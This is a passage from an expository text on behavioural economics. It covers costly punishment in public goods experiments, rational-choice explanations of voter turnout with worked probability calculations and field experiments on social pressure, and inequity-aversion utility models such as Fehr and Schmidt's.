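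This evidence concerns whether punishment is useful, not whether people want to punish. If anything, the groups that lost money strengthen the case against the self-interest model, because their members kept paying for fines that made the group poorer overall.

### Altruistic in effect or in motive

Fehr and Gächter's 2002 paper made "altruistic punishment" the usual name for fining a free rider at one's own expense. Elster (2005) explains that the name fits the consequences of the fine. Suppose A pays to fine B for cheating, the two never meet again, and B then behaves better towards C. The fine has cost A money and benefited C, but A may not have been thinking of C, or of anyone's benefit.

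People fine free riders even in the last round, when a fine destroys four units and can no longer improve anybody's behaviour within the experiment. A player who cared only about the total earned by everyone would never do this, though she would fine a free rider earlier if she expected him to reform and the later gains to exceed the cost. At least some people who fine in the last round must therefore want the free rider to lose money, or want to uphold a rule, whether or not anyone gains from it.

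### A preference or a habit

Some researchers call the disposition behind these fines strong reciprocity. A strong reciprocator returns good for good and harm for harm, even when this leaves her worse off and she expects nothing in return. This disposition is hard to explain by natural selection, for two reasons that Sigmund sets out. First, a few punishers in a population of free riders must fine constantly, which impoverishes the punishers and barely affects the free riders, so the trait cannot spread. Second, once punishers are common, people who contribute but never fine anyone do slightly better than the punishers whenever a free rider appears. These people become more common until too few punishers remain to deter free riding.

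Several models offer possible solutions to this problem. In some, selection acts between communities, and those with punishers outlast the rest. Critics reply that selfish migrants would soon erode the differences between communities, and defenders answer that punishment stops such migrants from prospering. Another model assumes that people copy the most common behavior and also fine those who don't fine free riders. Copying the majority helps a common trait persist but makes it harder for a rare one to spread. The experiments that Sigmund reviewed also found no evidence that people fine those who fail to punish.

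The model he presents as most promising makes participation optional. When free riders take over, people stop joining in, which leaves free riders with nobody to exploit. A few cooperators can then earn more by working together than by staying out, and punishers can become common again.

A rival explanation is that students in a laboratory are applying a habit from repeated dealings to a game in which it brings them no benefit. For most of human history, people seldom met someone they would never see again. Cheats had reason to avoid anyone known for getting angry, so a quick temper was useful. This explanation does not require selection specifically for punishing strangers.

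On this account, the woman who pays for a fine may know that she will never meet the man again and still want him to lose his money. In that case she has a preference for punishing him, and the account explains where it came from, much as a history of scarce food might explain a taste for sugar. Alternatively, she may feel, despite what the experimenter told her, that the fine will benefit her later. She would then be mistaken about the consequences, and her aims might be entirely selfish.

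Fehr and Gächter told players in the strictest sessions that nobody would meet twice, which makes a conscious mistake about this unlikely. Players could still have acted on a feeling that ignores the information. Behaviour hardly changed when a small chance of meeting again fell to zero, which fits both a settled preference for punishing and an automatic habit. The self-interest model fails to predict the punishment under either reading, but the two readings differ on whether the punisher would still want to impose the fine after thinking it over.

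### Players who misunderstand the game

A more damaging possibility is that many players do not understand that they would earn the most by keeping all their money. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play the public goods game with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. People contributed anyway, and the researchers concluded that confusion explains much of the apparent cooperation with humans.

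Wang and colleagues repeated the study with a quiz that players had to pass before starting, and reported that only 2.5% to 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024) that in one of Wang's two experiments, 74% of players still got the original study's comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz.

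The amount of confusion researchers find depends heavily on how they measure it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), only 2.8% of participants reported not fully understanding the task, and leaving them out did not change the results. But people often don't know that they have misunderstood something. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) instead tested participants' understanding, with one question on what was best for the player and another on what was best for the group. With short instructions, 43% got both right. Long instructions in the style economists favour reduced this to 32%, and an instructional tool raised it to 51%.

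Confusion could also explain why contributions decline over the rounds. Fehr and Gächter attribute the decline to willing cooperators who contribute less when they find that others are not doing their share. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...*, note that most experiments show players both what others contributed and what they earned themselves, so contributions might fall because players are disappointed in others or because they are learning how to make money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information in a study of 616 people in Switzerland and concluded that learning matters more.

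These findings weaken the evidence from contributions considerably, but they weaken the evidence from fines less. A player has to work out that she loses 0.6 on every unit she contributes, and she may fail to, but she is told the price of a fine and offered nothing in return. Random errors would also fall equally on high and low contributors, whereas Fehr and Gächter's players took more from those who had contributed less. The observers in Fehr and Fischbacher's dictator game had an even simpler task, with no project and no later rounds to think about. Still, some fines are surely mistakes. Players could take money from each other but not give it, so any slip counted as punishment, and Fehr and Gächter name error as one possible reason for the few fines that high contributors received.

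### Punishment outside the laboratory

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people pay to fine others in experiments but denied that this explains how real communities sustain cooperation. He read the ethnographic record as showing that people in small societies deal with cheats mostly through gossip, ridicule and exclusion. These sanctions require little of each participant, and groups often coordinate them so that nobody has to confront an offender alone. If players in an experiment can respond only by paying to fine someone, such fines may look more important than they are.

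Fehr and Gächter's everyday examples illustrate the difficulty. During the 1979 oil crisis, American drivers got into fistfights with people who pushed into the queue at petrol stations, and one driver shot a man dead for it. The case resembles a one-shot game because the drivers were mostly strangers and the risks were high, but it is an anecdote about a few very angry people.

Their other main example is the British miners' strike of 1984. Mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs, and made them sing alone in chapel. The punishment was on a large scale, but the punishers were the strike-breakers' neighbours and colleagues. They had a stake in the strike and their own reputations to consider, and each of them gave up very little by shunning someone. The case fits Guala's description at least as well as Fehr and Gächter's.

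The experimenters could reply that they designed the fine to isolate a motive, and that it can do so even if such fines are uncommon in daily life. One experiment that Sigmund describes addresses the separate question of how often people choose a costly penalty when a cheap one is available. Between rounds of the public goods game, players could give money to one another, so they could punish a free rider at no cost by withholding a gift. They still paid to fine others, but they spent less on fines than players without that option and aimed them more narrowly at free riders.

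## Voting when one vote almost never matters

Many people vote in national elections even where the law does not require it, although voting takes perhaps half an hour and one vote almost never changes who wins. A player who pays to fine a free rider in an experiment at least makes him lose money. Turnout is evidence about motives from ordinary life, on a much larger scale than any laboratory experiment. It is also harder to interpret than a fine, because voters might be moved by their neighbours, their party or their opinions about who should govern.

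### The calculus of voting

Anthony Downs gave the standard account in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A person votes if

*pB* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes who wins by making or breaking a tie. *B* is how much better off she would be if her candidate won, and *C* is the time and effort voting takes her. In the self-interest model, *B* includes only material benefits such as lower taxes or a larger pension.

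Timothy Feddersen, a political economist, worked out *p* for an electorate of 5 million with a formula from the game theorist Roger Myerson. The formula assumes that each candidate's total varies randomly around an expected number of votes, *x* for one and *y* for the other. When *x* and *y* are close and add up to *n*, it comes to roughly

*p* ≈ e^(−(√*x* − √*y*)²) / √(2π*n*)

Suppose voters expect a split of 50.1% to 49.9%, so that *x* is 2,505,000 and *y* is 2,495,000. The square roots differ by about 3.16, which squared is 10. The top of the fraction is then e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and the bottom is about 5,600. So *p* is about 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 123 million, and the benefit must be about 123 million times the cost. Even if a selfish voter values the effort of voting at only one cent, she needs to gain about $1.2 million from her candidate's victory.

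In an expected dead heat, *x* equals *y*, the top of the fraction is 1, and *p* = 1/√(2π*n*), or about 1 in 5,600. The benefit then needs to be only $56 to justify a one-cent cost. The difference is so large because random variation typically moves the margin by only about 2,200 votes in an electorate of this size, so an expected lead of 10,000 votes is unlikely to disappear by chance.

*On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020) collects the main estimates of *p* for real elections. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin put the average for the 2008 American presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter relied less on assumptions about how votes vary, because they used the actual margins in roughly 17,000 elections to the House of Representatives and 40,000 to state legislatures. The last column below shows how much a selfish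 voter would have to gain from the result to justify a cost of $5.

| Election | Chance that one vote decides it | Gain needed to justify a $5 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million voters, expected dead heat | 1 in 5,600 | $28,000 |
| 5 million voters, expected split 50.1 to 49.9 | 1 in 123 million | $617 million |
| US state legislature | 1 in 15,000 | $75,000 |
| US House of Representatives | 1 in 89,000 | $445,000 |
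| US president, 2008 | 1 in 60 million | $300 million |

If a presidential candidate would save a voter $10,000 in taxes, her expected gain from voting is about a sixtieth of a cent, because one vote is so unlikely to decide the election. The self-interest model therefore predicts that almost nobody votes in large elections, but tens of millions of people do.

Rational choice theorists have proposed many repairs to their account of voting. Gray and Wuffle (2005), in *Vindicating Anthony Downs*, quote Donald Green and Ian Shapiro's 1994 complaint that these theorists had "trotted out an astonishing variety of conjectures" about the costs and benefits of voting and still could not explain why people vote. Bernard Grofman, paraphrasing Morris Fiorina, called turnout the paradox that ate rational choice. The repairs rest on quite different assumptions, and some work better than the complaint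 suggests.

### A sense of duty

Downs suggested that some people vote to keep democracy alive. Geys points out in *‘Rational’ Theories of Voter Turnout* that this explanation has the original problem again, because one vote is very unlikely to save democracy and people who stay at home benefit from democracy too.

In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a benefit that does not depend on the result. In their version, a person votes if

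*pB* + *D* > *C*

The duty term, *D*, is the value a voter gets from the act of voting itself. It may be the satisfaction of doing what a citizen should, or the pleasure of backing a candidate as a fan cheers for a team. If voting costs her $5 and *D* is worth $6, she votes whatever the polls show.

Adding *D* accounts for high turnout, but since *pB* is close to zero, the condition for voting shrinks to *D* > *C*, which means people vote for reasons that have little to do with choosing a government. Geys also objects that the theory predicts nothing until someone explains why *D* is large for some people and small for others. This is the general objection that an added term can fit any behaviour, applied to turnout. The version in which people vote to cheer for a candidate also struggles to explain strategic votes for a second choice, because nobody needs to cheer for a candidate they like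 less.

Ordeshook (2006) replied that nobody complains of a tautology when we explain a visit to a restaurant by a growling stomach. But we have evidence of hunger apart from the visit. For example, we can predict when someone will want to eat from when they last ate. The duty term needs the same kind of evidence. In surveys, people who express a stronger sense of civic duty are more likely to report voting, but Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) point out in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* that praising voting may be a result of being a voter rather than a cause.

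### Avoiding the worst regret

In 1974, John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed a different rule for how people choose, without changing their assumed motives. They argued that voters do not know *p*, the probability that their vote will decide the election, and so cannot use it to calculate the expected benefit of voting. A voter might instead compare the most she could regret each choice and pick the one with the smaller maximum regret.

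Suppose a voter wants to minimize the largest regret she could face. Voting costs her $5, and her candidate's victory is worth $1,000 to her. If she votes and it makes no difference, she regrets the $5. If she stays at home and her vote would have changed the result, she regrets the $995 she could have gained. She therefore votes to avoid the larger regret. In this simple version of the rule, anyone who values their candidate's victory at more than twice the cost of voting will vote.

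The problem with this rule is that it ignores *p*. A voter who follows it treats a chance of 1 in 60 million the same as a chance of 1 in 10, so turnout should not depend on how close the race is. Geys describes a voter who doesn't care which of the two main parties wins and sensibly stays at home. If a fringe party she hates enters the race, the rule requires her to vote, in case that party wins by a single vote.

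People are not this cautious elsewhere. Many do not insure against floods or earthquakes, even when the insurance costs less than the average loss it covers, and it is unclear why they would become so cautious about voting. Voters also know more than the theory assumes, because they can tell that *p* is small even though they cannot give an exact figure.

### When everyone makes the same calculation

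The value of *p* depends on what other people do. If everyone else thought voting was pointless and stayed at home, one person could choose the government. In the early 1980s John Ledyard, and separately Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal, analysed turnout as a game in which each voter takes the others' decisions into account.

Some of these games have equilibria with high turnout. Suppose that two candidates have 1,000 supporters each, that voting costs $1, that a win is worth $10 to each supporter, and that a coin toss settles a tie. If everyone votes, the candidates tie and each has an even chance of winning. If one supporter stays home instead, their candidate is certain to lose, so that supporter gives up $5 on average to save $1. Each supporter therefore does better by voting when everyone else votes, and the same would be true with a million supporters on each side.

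This equilibrium depends on everyone being sure that everyone else will vote. If each supporter has a 1% chance of being too ill to vote, about ten people on each side will drop out, but rarely the same number. The chance that one vote decides the election then falls to about 9%, so a vote is worth about 90 cents, and a healthy supporter does better to stay home and save her dollar.

Palfrey and Rosenthal showed in 1985 that when people in a large electorate are unsure of one another's costs and preferences, only those whose duty term exceeds their cost will vote. Kaplow and Kominers explain that some people still vote in Ledyard's model, but only the very few whose costs are close to zero. The outcome would be attractive because it would reflect how strongly each side feels as well as its size, since people who care more will accept a higher cost. But if the model includes even a small duty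 term, dutiful voters outnumber these calculating ones so heavily that the effect disappears.

### Not knowing how popular the candidates are

Myerson's formula assumes that voters know the expected split exactly, so the result is uncertain only because individual decisions vary randomly. In an electorate of millions, this variation nearly averages out, and the result is close to certain unless voters expect a tie. Real voters rely on opinion polls, which may be wrong by several points. Myatt (2012), in *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout*, argues that this uncertainty resolves much of the paradox.

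Myatt builds on a neglected result by Good and Mayer from 1975. Let *h* be the probability density that a voter assigns to an exactly even division of support. If everyone votes, then

*p* = *h* / 2*n*

If the leader's true support in the electorate of 5 million is equally likely to be anything from 47.6% to 52.6%, the middle of the range is still 50.1%. The range is 0.05 wide, so *h* is 1/0.05, or 20, and *p* is 20/10,000,000, or 1 in 500,000. This is about 250 times the figure for a known split of 50.1 to 49.9. If a dead heat is expected, the same uncertainty instead reduces *p* from 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 500,000.

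Good and Mayer did not allow people to stay at home. Myatt's model does, and it yields a rule of thumb in which the expected turnout rate is approximately

(*B*/*C*) / (population × width of the 95% confidence interval for the leader's support)

In a region of 100,000 people where polls put the leader's support between 57% and 62%, if the benefit is 2,500 times the cost of voting, expected turnout is 2,500/(100,000 × 0.05), or 50%. The trailing candidate's supporters vote at a higher rate. When everyone has the same costs, this difference in turnout exactly cancels the leader's expected advantage. For example, if the leader has 60% support on average, the trailing candidate's supporters vote at one and a half times the rate of the leader's supporters. When costs vary between people, the difference in turnout cancels only part of the advantage.

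Myatt's voters will therefore turn out in large numbers only if the stakes are large. In a region of a million people with the same quality of polling, half the population will vote only if a 1 in 25,000 chance of changing the result is enough to persuade them. If voting costs $5, the result has to be worth $125,000 to each of them. As Myatt acknowledges, few elections make that much difference to an ordinary person's income, so uncertainty alone does not allow the self-interest model to explain high turnout.

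### Voting for other people's benefit

A voter who cares even slightly about others has more at stake. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that in a larger electorate a vote is less likely to be pivotal but would benefit more people if it were, and that these two effects roughly cancel out.

Let *N* be the population, *b* the amount by which the better candidate would benefit each person, and *f* Edgeworth's fraction, the value that the voter puts on a stranger's dollar compared with her own. The benefit is then *B* = *fNb*, ignoring her own small share. If *p* is inversely proportional to the population, we can write it as *k*/*N*, where *k* depends on how close and how uncertain the race is. Multiplying the two gives

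*pB* = *kfb*

and the size of the population cancels out.

In Myatt's example, a voter believes that her candidate would improve each person's life by $250 a year for five years, or $1,250 in all, and she values a stranger's dollar at a hundredth of a cent. With a million people, the benefit *B* is worth $125,000 to her. If her vote has a 1 in 25,000 chance (*p*) of securing that benefit, it is worth $5, which just covers her cost of voting. In a country ten times larger, *B* would be ten times higher and *p* ten times lower, so her vote would still be worth $5. Gifts in dictator games suggest that people value a stranger's dollar at far more than a hundredth of a cent, even after a heavy discount for the doubts about those gifts.

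Myatt found this idea persuasive but incomplete, because Edlin and his colleagues did not fully model how voters respond to one another, as his own model does. A harder problem is that the voter must be confident she knows which candidate is better for everyone, when perhaps half of her fellow citizens are equally confident of the opposite. The more seriously she takes their disagreement, the smaller *b* becomes. Geys also reports James Fowler's argument that if an election merely moves money from one group to another, a person who cares equally about everyone has no reason to vote, while someone who cares more about one of the groups does.

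The theory also implies that turnout should vary widely between states. According to Kaplow and Kominers, the chance of one vote deciding the 2008 presidential election was around 1 in 10 million in a handful of states and below 1 in a billion in several others. If voting costs someone $5 and she expects a benefit of $1,250 for each of 300 million Americans, voting in one of the most competitive states is worthwhile if she values a stranger's dollar at 0.013 cents or more. Where the chance is 1 in a billion, she has to value it at 1.3 cents or more, a hundred times as much. Actual turnout varied far less between states than this implies. Altruism can make voting reasonable in a close election, but it does not seem to be the main difference between voters and non-voters.

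### Doing one's part

In another group of theories, people ask what everyone should do rather than what their own vote will achieve. Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni, following John Harsanyi, assume that people get a warm glow from following the rule that would make society best off if everybody followed it. Stephen Coate and Michael Conlin assume instead that each person follows the rule that would be best for their own side.

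Because voting is burdensome, the best rule requires it only of those who can vote most easily, and only of as many as their side needs. If the opposition is tiny, nearly everyone can stay home without failing in their duty. Turnout in these models therefore depends on how burdensome voting is and how strong the other side is, even though no individual expects to cast the deciding vote. These models improve on simply adding a duty term because they predict when the duty will be strong.

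But the theory still has to assume that people want to do their part. A selfish member of the group would leave the voting to others, just as a selfish player leaves the fining to others in a public goods game. Geys makes this criticism of earlier models in which groups turn out because their members' combined gain outweighs the burden of voting. Some later models try to give each member an individual reason to vote. In Arthur Schram's, leaders vote because they need credibility when they urge others to vote, and others vote because the leaders press them to. In Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's, all members enforce a norm of voting on one another. Enforcement works better when members meet often, when exclusion hurts more, and when they can easily see who voted.

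Two other families of theories do less to explain why people vote at all. In the first, poorly informed people stay at home, even when voting takes no time, effort or money, to leave the decision to those who know more. This may explain who abstains, but it assumes that the others want to vote. In the second, people learn from experience, and someone whose candidate won after she voted is more likely to vote again. Learning models can generate high turnout, but when Geys reviewed them in 2006, he knew of no direct evidence that voters learn this way. A simpler version holds that voting becomes a habit whatever the result.

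### Letters about the neighbours

Gerber, Donald Green and colleagues tested the duty term directly. They divided it into two parts: the satisfaction a person gets from doing her duty when nobody knows, and the effect of what other people will think of her, which matters more the more likely they are to find out. Publicity could also backfire. In earlier research, telling people "don't you dare litter" had led to more littering than telling them nothing.

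The experiment took place before Michigan's August 2006 primary, in which most candidates for statewide office had no opponent. Eleven days before the vote, about 80,000 households received one of four letters, and another 99,999 received none. Turnout was 29.7% among registered voters who received no letter, according to J-PAL's summary, *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*.

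| What the letter contained | Rise in turnout, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A reminder that voting is a civic duty | 1.8 |
| The reminder, and notice that researchers were studying who voted | 2.5 |
| The reminder, and the household's own voting record | 4.9 |
| The reminder, and the voting records of the household and its neighbours | 8.1 |

The last two letters also said that another letter after the election would report who had voted. None of the letters made a vote more likely to be pivotal, changed what the candidates would do in office or made voting easier. All four contained the appeal to duty, so the 6.3-point difference between the first and the last comes from the threat of exposure and not from being reminded of the election. The letter about neighbours cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with about $20 for a typical door-to-door campaign. Many recipients called to demand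 to be taken off the mailing list.

These results provide the independent evidence that the duty term lacked, at least for the part that depends on other people's opinions. They are weaker evidence against the self-interest model than a fine in an anonymous game, because neighbours meet again and a bad reputation can harm them. Italy used to post non-voters' names outside the town hall and stamp "Did not vote" on their certificates of good conduct, which could make it harder to get a job or a place in daycare. Someone in Michigan who skipped a quiet primary seems unlikely to have faced a comparable material loss, though the experiment cannot exclude one. The letters also do not explain why nearly 30% of people who received no letter voted, and about 62% of people stayed at home even after receiving a letter that said their neighbours would be told.

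*Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the neighbours letter experiment in a much higher-profile election, the June 2012 vote on whether to remove Wisconsin's governor. The letter went to some of the people whom a campaign group had identified as likely supporters of the governor's opponent. Among those who received no letter, about 65% voted. The letter's effect was smaller than in Michigan but still substantial, especially among people who seldom voted. Letters that urged recipients to do their civic duty worked about as well as letters that urged them to defeat the governor.

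In both states, the letters also raised turnout in later elections. In Michigan, J-PAL reports an effect in November 2006 and in two 2008 primaries, but not in the 2008 presidential election. This fits the idea that voting is a habit. Another possible explanation is that campaigns concentrate on people who voted last time, but Rogers and colleagues found little sign of this in contact records from the Obama campaign and its allies. Some recipients may also have kept believing that someone was watching.

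### Voting in order to say so

Many people have friends or relatives who ask whether they voted. In *Voting to Tell Others*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2016) estimated how much this question is worth as a reason to vote. In their model, a non-voter who is asked must either admit the truth and feel ashamed or lie and dislike lying, while a voter avoids both.

In 2011, researchers visited homes near Chicago and asked people to take part in a short survey. They used official records to choose only households where either all registered members had voted in the 2010 congressional election or none had. Some households found a flyer on their door the day before. When the flyer mentioned that the survey would ask about voting, participation by non-voting households fell by 20%. Cutting the payment for the survey from $10 to nothing had a similar effect.

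The researchers then gave people an incentive to say that they had not voted. For some, this answer shortened a ten-minute survey by eight minutes, and for others it earned $5. Without an incentive, about half of the non-voters falsely claimed to have voted. The incentive reduced that share by 12 percentage points. Among people who had voted, it raised the share who falsely denied it by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Voters were evidently reluctant to lie or to give up credit for voting.

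From these choices, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that people would pay an average of $7 to have a surveyor think they had voted, and $7 to avoid lying about it. People reported being asked about five times after the election whether they had voted. As a reason to vote, the prospect of being asked was worth about $18 to voters and $13 to non-voters. Little of this was pride, since even people who could truthfully say yes preferred, on average, not to be asked. Voters registered as Republicans were an exception and seemed keen to talk, perhaps because their party had just done well.

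These sums would easily outweigh the inconvenience of a short trip to the polls, but they explain little of the turnout. The researchers predicted that if nobody ever asked people whether they had voted, turnout in the area would fall by only 2 points from about 60%, because most people have strong enough other reasons to vote or not to vote. The researchers also tried to raise turnout by announcing that they would visit after the election, but the results were inconclusive. Turnout rose by 1.3 points in 2010, which was borderline statistically significant, and by 0.1 points in 2012. The 2-point estimate may be too low, because a stranger's question probably matters less than a friend's, but it implies that other motives explain most voting.

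### Cost and closeness

The self-interest model badly mispredicts how many people vote, but it is better at predicting what makes turnout rise or fall. Geys finds that the evidence generally supports two of the model's predictions, that fewer people vote when voting is more burdensome and that more vote when the contest is close or important.

The evidence on cost is consistent with people voting out of a sense of duty. If people vote when *D* exceeds *C*, a rise in *C*, such as a longer queue, keeps at home those whose sense of duty was only just strong enough, even if their reasons for voting are unselfish.

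The modest rise in turnout in close races is more doubtful support for the model. Thomas Schwartz pointed out that even in a close race, the chance of casting a pivotal vote is only negligibly higher. Close races also attract more publicity, campaign spending and door-to-door canvassing, which Kaplow and Kominers suggest may explain the higher turnout. They cite field experiments by Alan Gerber and others, published in 2017, in which people's beliefs about how close the race was had essentially no effect on whether they voted. And in places where one party always wins, a single vote usually has a better chance of mattering in the primary than in the general election, yet fewer people vote in the primary.

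Making voting easier may not raise turnout as self-interest predicts. Kaplow and Kominers discuss Patricia Funk's finding that postal voting has competing effects on turnout. It saves voters a trip to the polls, but it also reduces the duty term because their neighbours no longer see them go.

These motives also affect how well an election reflects what people want. Kaplow and Kominers show that if duty and cost are unrelated to people's political preferences, those who vote are a fair sample of the population, however few they are. If duty or cost is related to those preferences, either candidate can win. Suppose 60% of citizens prefer one candidate and 40% the other, but the smaller group feels a stronger duty to vote, so 60% of its members turn out compared with 30% of the larger group. The less popular candidate then wins, with the votes of 24% of citizens against 18%.

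## Utility functions that include other people

The function *u* = *m* − *c*/2 fits the woman who fined the cheat, but anyone who always ranked outcomes by it would be spiteful. She would refuse low offers in the ultimatum game and give nothing in the dictator game. If the other person's money counted in her favour instead, she would give some away but never refuse an offer or fine anybody. Real people both give money away and punish others, so economists have looked for one function that explains why people are generous in some situations and hostile in others, and that still fits their behaviour when the game changes.

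### Minding being behind and being ahead

The best-known formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). Suppose a person receives *x* and one other person receives *y*. Her utility is

*U* = *x* − α(*y* − *x*) if she has less than the other person

*U* = *x* − β(*x* − *y*) if she has more

Here α (alpha) measures how much she dislikes being behind, and β (beta) measures how much she dislikes being ahead. Both are zero for a selfish person. Fehr and Schmidt call anyone else inequity averse. They assume that β is never larger than α, because people usually mind being behind more. They also keep β below 1, since someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. In larger groups, she compares herself with each of the others and averages the gaps. She does not mind inequality between two other people.

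A dictator who hands over a dollar loses a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so she gains if 2β is more than 1. She should keep giving until the split is equal if her β is above one half, and give nothing if it is below. But in an experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% of dictators gave more than nothing but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the mismatch and suggest a curved function, in which each extra dollar of advantage bothers a person more than the last.

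Someone who has less than another person will pay to reduce that person's payoff if the price is low enough. If the woman and the cheat were the only two players, the dollar she spends would cost him three and narrow the gap between them by two, so she would pay if her α were above one half.

### How low an offer a responder will refuse

Let *s* be the share offered to the responder in an ultimatum game, with *s* below one half. If he accepts, he gets *s*, the proposer gets 1 − *s*, and he is behind by 1 − 2*s*. His utility is *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). If he refuses, both get nothing, there is no gap, and his utility is zero. He therefore refuses when *s* is less than α(1 − 2*s*), which rearranges to

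*s* < α / (1 + 2α)

He refuses anything below 20% if α is one third, and anything below a third if α is 1. The threshold approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so he always accepts an equal split.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles and found averages of 0.469 and 0.331. The averages have changed as the data have grown. Fehr and Charness quoted an overall α of 0.434 in March 2024 and raised it to 0.533 that September, with a β of 0.326 (Fehr and Charness 2024). The 0.533 is in Fehr and Schmidt's notation. Fehr and Charness report it as −0.533 because they define α as the weight on the other person's payoff, which is negative for someone who dislikes being behind.

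| Experiments | Average α | A person with this α refuses less than |
|---|---|---|
| All, December 2022 figure | 0.469 | 24% |
| All, March 2024 figure | 0.434 | 23% |
| All, September 2024 figure | 0.533 | 26% |
| Dictator games only | 0.266 | 17% |
| Strategic games only | 0.727 | 30% |

In a strategic game, such as the ultimatum game, a player's earnings also depend on what others do. The 30% threshold is close to how responders behave, but the match is partly circular because researchers estimated many of the strategic values from ultimatum games. The dictator figure is a fairer test. Someone with an α of 0.266 would accept 20% of the money, an offer that student responders refuse about half the time. If α measured only a dislike of unequal outcomes, it should not nearly triple in strategic games. Nunnari and Pozzi think that in those games it also reflects a wish to repay bad treatment.

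The threshold of a person with the average α also differs from the average threshold. To match the ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. The average α is then 0.85, which implies a threshold of 31%, but the average of the four groups' thresholds is only 22%, because the few people with a very high α raise the average α much more than the average threshold. On these assumptions, even a selfish proposer should offer a third of the money, since 90% of responders would accept it. Everyone would accept 4/9, but offering that much would leave her with less on average.

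Two results contradict the formula. The threshold is a fraction of the sum, so the size of the sum should make no difference, but refusals nearly disappeared at the highest stakes in India. The Au and Gnau also often refused offers of more than half the money, which the formula rules out for anyone with a β below 1.

### Fining a free rider

Punishment is a harder test, because a player in a group compares herself with several people at once. In the numerical example of the public goods game, three contributors end with 24 units each and the free rider with 44, and each unit spent on a fine takes three from him. If one contributor alone fines him and spends 1 unit, she has 23 and he has 41, so the gap between them narrows from 20 to 18. But she is now 1 unit behind each of the other two contributors, so her three gaps still add up to 20. She has spent a unit without reducing the total, so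 no value of α would make her fine him.

The result changes if the others fine him too. If each contributor spends 2.5 units, the free rider loses 22.5 and all four players end with 21.5. If one contributor spent a unit less, she would have 22.5, the free rider 24.5 and the other two 21.5, which would put her 2 behind him and 1 ahead of each of them. Averaged over the three other players, these gaps would lower her utility by (2α + 2β)/3, while the unit she saved would raise it by 1. She therefore spends the full 2.5 units if α + β is more than 1.5.

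Most people seem to fall short of that. The September 2024 averages for α and β sum to 0.86, and those for strategic games to 0.94. Some people are well above the average, but three of them would have to be in the same group and each expect the others to pay.

Fehr and Schmidt reached a more hopeful conclusion because they were explaining an earlier experiment, in which most fines took about five units for each unit spent. At that ratio, a lone punisher narrows her gap with the free rider by more than she falls behind the other contributors combined, so an α above 1.5 is enough to make her punish. With their assumed spread of preferences, they calculated that 61% of groups would contain people able to sustain full cooperation. If fines take only three units, the same calculation gives about 20%. Yet in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, where fines did take three units, 84% of students fined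 someone at least once.

The function is better at explaining punishment by outside observers. Suppose an observer with 50 points watches a dictator keep all 100 and give the recipient nothing. If she spends a point on a fine, she narrows her gap with the dictator by 2 points and her gap with the recipient by 1. Averaged over the two of them, this is worth α + β/2 to her, so she will pay if that sum is above 1. Some people plausibly meet this condition. However, the function cannot explain antisocial punishment, because a player who fines a more generous contributor pays to widen a gap that already favours her.

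Anger more easily explains why a contributor would fine a free rider when no one else does. If she wants him to lose money because of what he did, she need not care that she falls slightly behind two people who did nothing wrong. Inequality aversion may add to her anger and help explain why larger gaps attract larger fines. But it cannot be her whole reason for acting alone when every three units she takes from him cost her one.

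### Rival models

Other economists have proposed different motives. In *ERC* (2000), Bolton and Ockenfels assume that a person cares about her own money and her relative standing, measured by her share of the total. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin assume that she wants to raise the total and help whoever has least. Further models include factors other than payoffs, such as what the other person intended or expected, or who is watching.

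| Model | What matters besides one's own money | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | Gaps with each other person | A person may pay to pull down someone richer, but never someone poorer |
| Ockenfels and Bolton | One's share of the total | It makes no difference which other player pays a fine |
| Charness and Rabin, without reciprocity | The total and the lowest payoff | Nobody pays to make another person worse off |
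| Reciprocity | Whether the other person meant well | A responder refuses a low offer more readily if the proposer chose it |
| Guilt aversion | What the other person expected | A dictator gives more if she thinks the recipient expects more |
| Image | How the act looks to others or oneself | People give less when nobody can see |

Fines on free riders count against Ockenfels and Bolton's model. Each contributor in the example holds 24 of 116 units, or 20.7%. If she spends 1 unit on a fine that takes 3, she holds 23 of 112, or 20.5%. Her share falls, so in the model she has no reason to pay for the fine. A fine that takes 5 would raise her share, but by the same amount whether she fined a free rider or a fellow contributor. Fehr and Schmidt raise this objection, and in most places players do aim their fines mainly at low contributors. Fehr and Schmidt add that in the model a very small advantage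 does not bother anyone, so a dictator who wants more money would never give exactly half, yet a substantial minority of dictators do.

Charness and Rabin's function is

*U* = (1 − λ)*x* + λ[δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

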